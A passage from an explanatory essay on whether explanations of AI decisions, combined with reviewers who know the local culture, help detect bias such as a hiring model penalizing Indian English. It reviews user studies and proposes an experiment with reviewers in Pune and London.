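The disadvantage is that readers may draw conclusions about the whole model from a single case. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites several studies that found this, and reports interviews with nine people about what they could learn from three such explanations. If "did the needful" lowers one applicant's score, a reviewer may conclude that the model penalizes Indian English in general. That would be a reasonable suspicion to test. The opposite mistake is worse for finding hidden bias. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong in one applicant's explanation may conclude that the model is fair, even though that applicant never used the phrase.

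Explanations can change how fair people think a model is without helping them judge it more accurately. Suppose people examine ten fair models and ten unfair ones. Without explanations, they call two of the fair models and five of the unfair ones unfair. With explanations, the numbers rise to five and eight. They correctly flag three more unfair models but also wrongly flag three more fair ones, so the explanations have made them more suspicious without helping them tell fair models from unfair ones. A study that tested only unfair models would report a success. In the dog-breed experiment described earlier, seeing influential training images similarly lowered people's ratings of both normal and biased models.

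More general evidence on explanations is mixed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes research in which explanations did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing only the model's confidence. It also cites a survey that found inconsistent results across user studies on trust, understanding and performance. In one experiment with 100 people, longer explanations slowed participants down and left them less satisfied. This result may not hold everywhere, because one psychological study in Peters and Carman's overview found that Malaysians preferred more detailed explanations of unclear situations than Americans did.

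People can also design explanations that make an unfair model look fair. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which misleading explanations made people 9.8 times as likely to trust a flawed model.

### Asking local people to read them

One response is to give the explanations to people who know the culture. The loan experiment offers some support for this, because the hint that helped participants included which universities were associated with women, and someone who already knew those universities would not have needed that part. But the researchers also told participants that the model was biased, which people can't learn from knowing the culture.

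Local people may not need an explanation to notice some biases. Someone in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance and gets American rules can see the mistake in the answer, and a teacher in India would quickly notice an arithmetic problem priced in Bangladeshi taka. But an interview score of 2.4 looks the same whether the applicant answered badly or the model marked them down for their English, so even a reviewer in Pune would need many scores to compare or an explanation that identified the phrase that lowered the score. Explanations and local knowledge are therefore most likely to be useful together when a model makes decisions about people.

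Local readers also need explanations they can use. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on AI systems that diagnose patients in sub-Saharan Africa, points out that designers have made tools such as LIME and SHAP mainly for technical and clinical readers. It proposes giving doctors details of the training data and of how well the system works for local patients, and giving patients a plain account in their own language. The paper argues for this as good practice but does not test whether patients who got such an account would notice more mistakes.

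Working in groups may help people without technical training understand explanations of AI. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2026), in *Better Together*, gave such explanations to eight focus groups and 12 individuals. Group members pooled what they understood, but how well this worked depended heavily on how they got along. Individuals concentrated better but had nobody to discuss ideas with. In a community audit, one member might recognize a phrase the others had missed, or a confident member might persuade everyone that it was unimportant. Having people write down their concerns separately before they meet could preserve some of the advantages of working alone and in a group.

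Local people won't always agree either. Annotators who judged chatbot answers to Arabic prompts gave some answers every rating from 1 to 5. People can also share the bias they are supposed to find. A recruiter in Pune who has spent years telling applicants to avoid "did the needful" may think the model was right to penalize it, and a professional in Lagos may see nothing odd in marriage advice that would surprise people in a village. An auditor should therefore choose readers who differ in age, class, religion and region, and keep each reader's judgment, not only the majority's.

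Researchers could test local reading directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could train one interview model to penalize Indian English and another to ignore it, then ask reviewers in Pune and London to assess both without telling them what to look for. Half the reviewers in each city would see only transcripts and scores, and the other half would also see which phrases affected each score. If only the reviewers in Pune could tell the models apart, and only with explanations, finding the bias would require both the explanations and a reader who knew the culture. If the reviewers in Pune did just as well without explanations, an auditor would do better to spend money on more local reviewers than on explanations.
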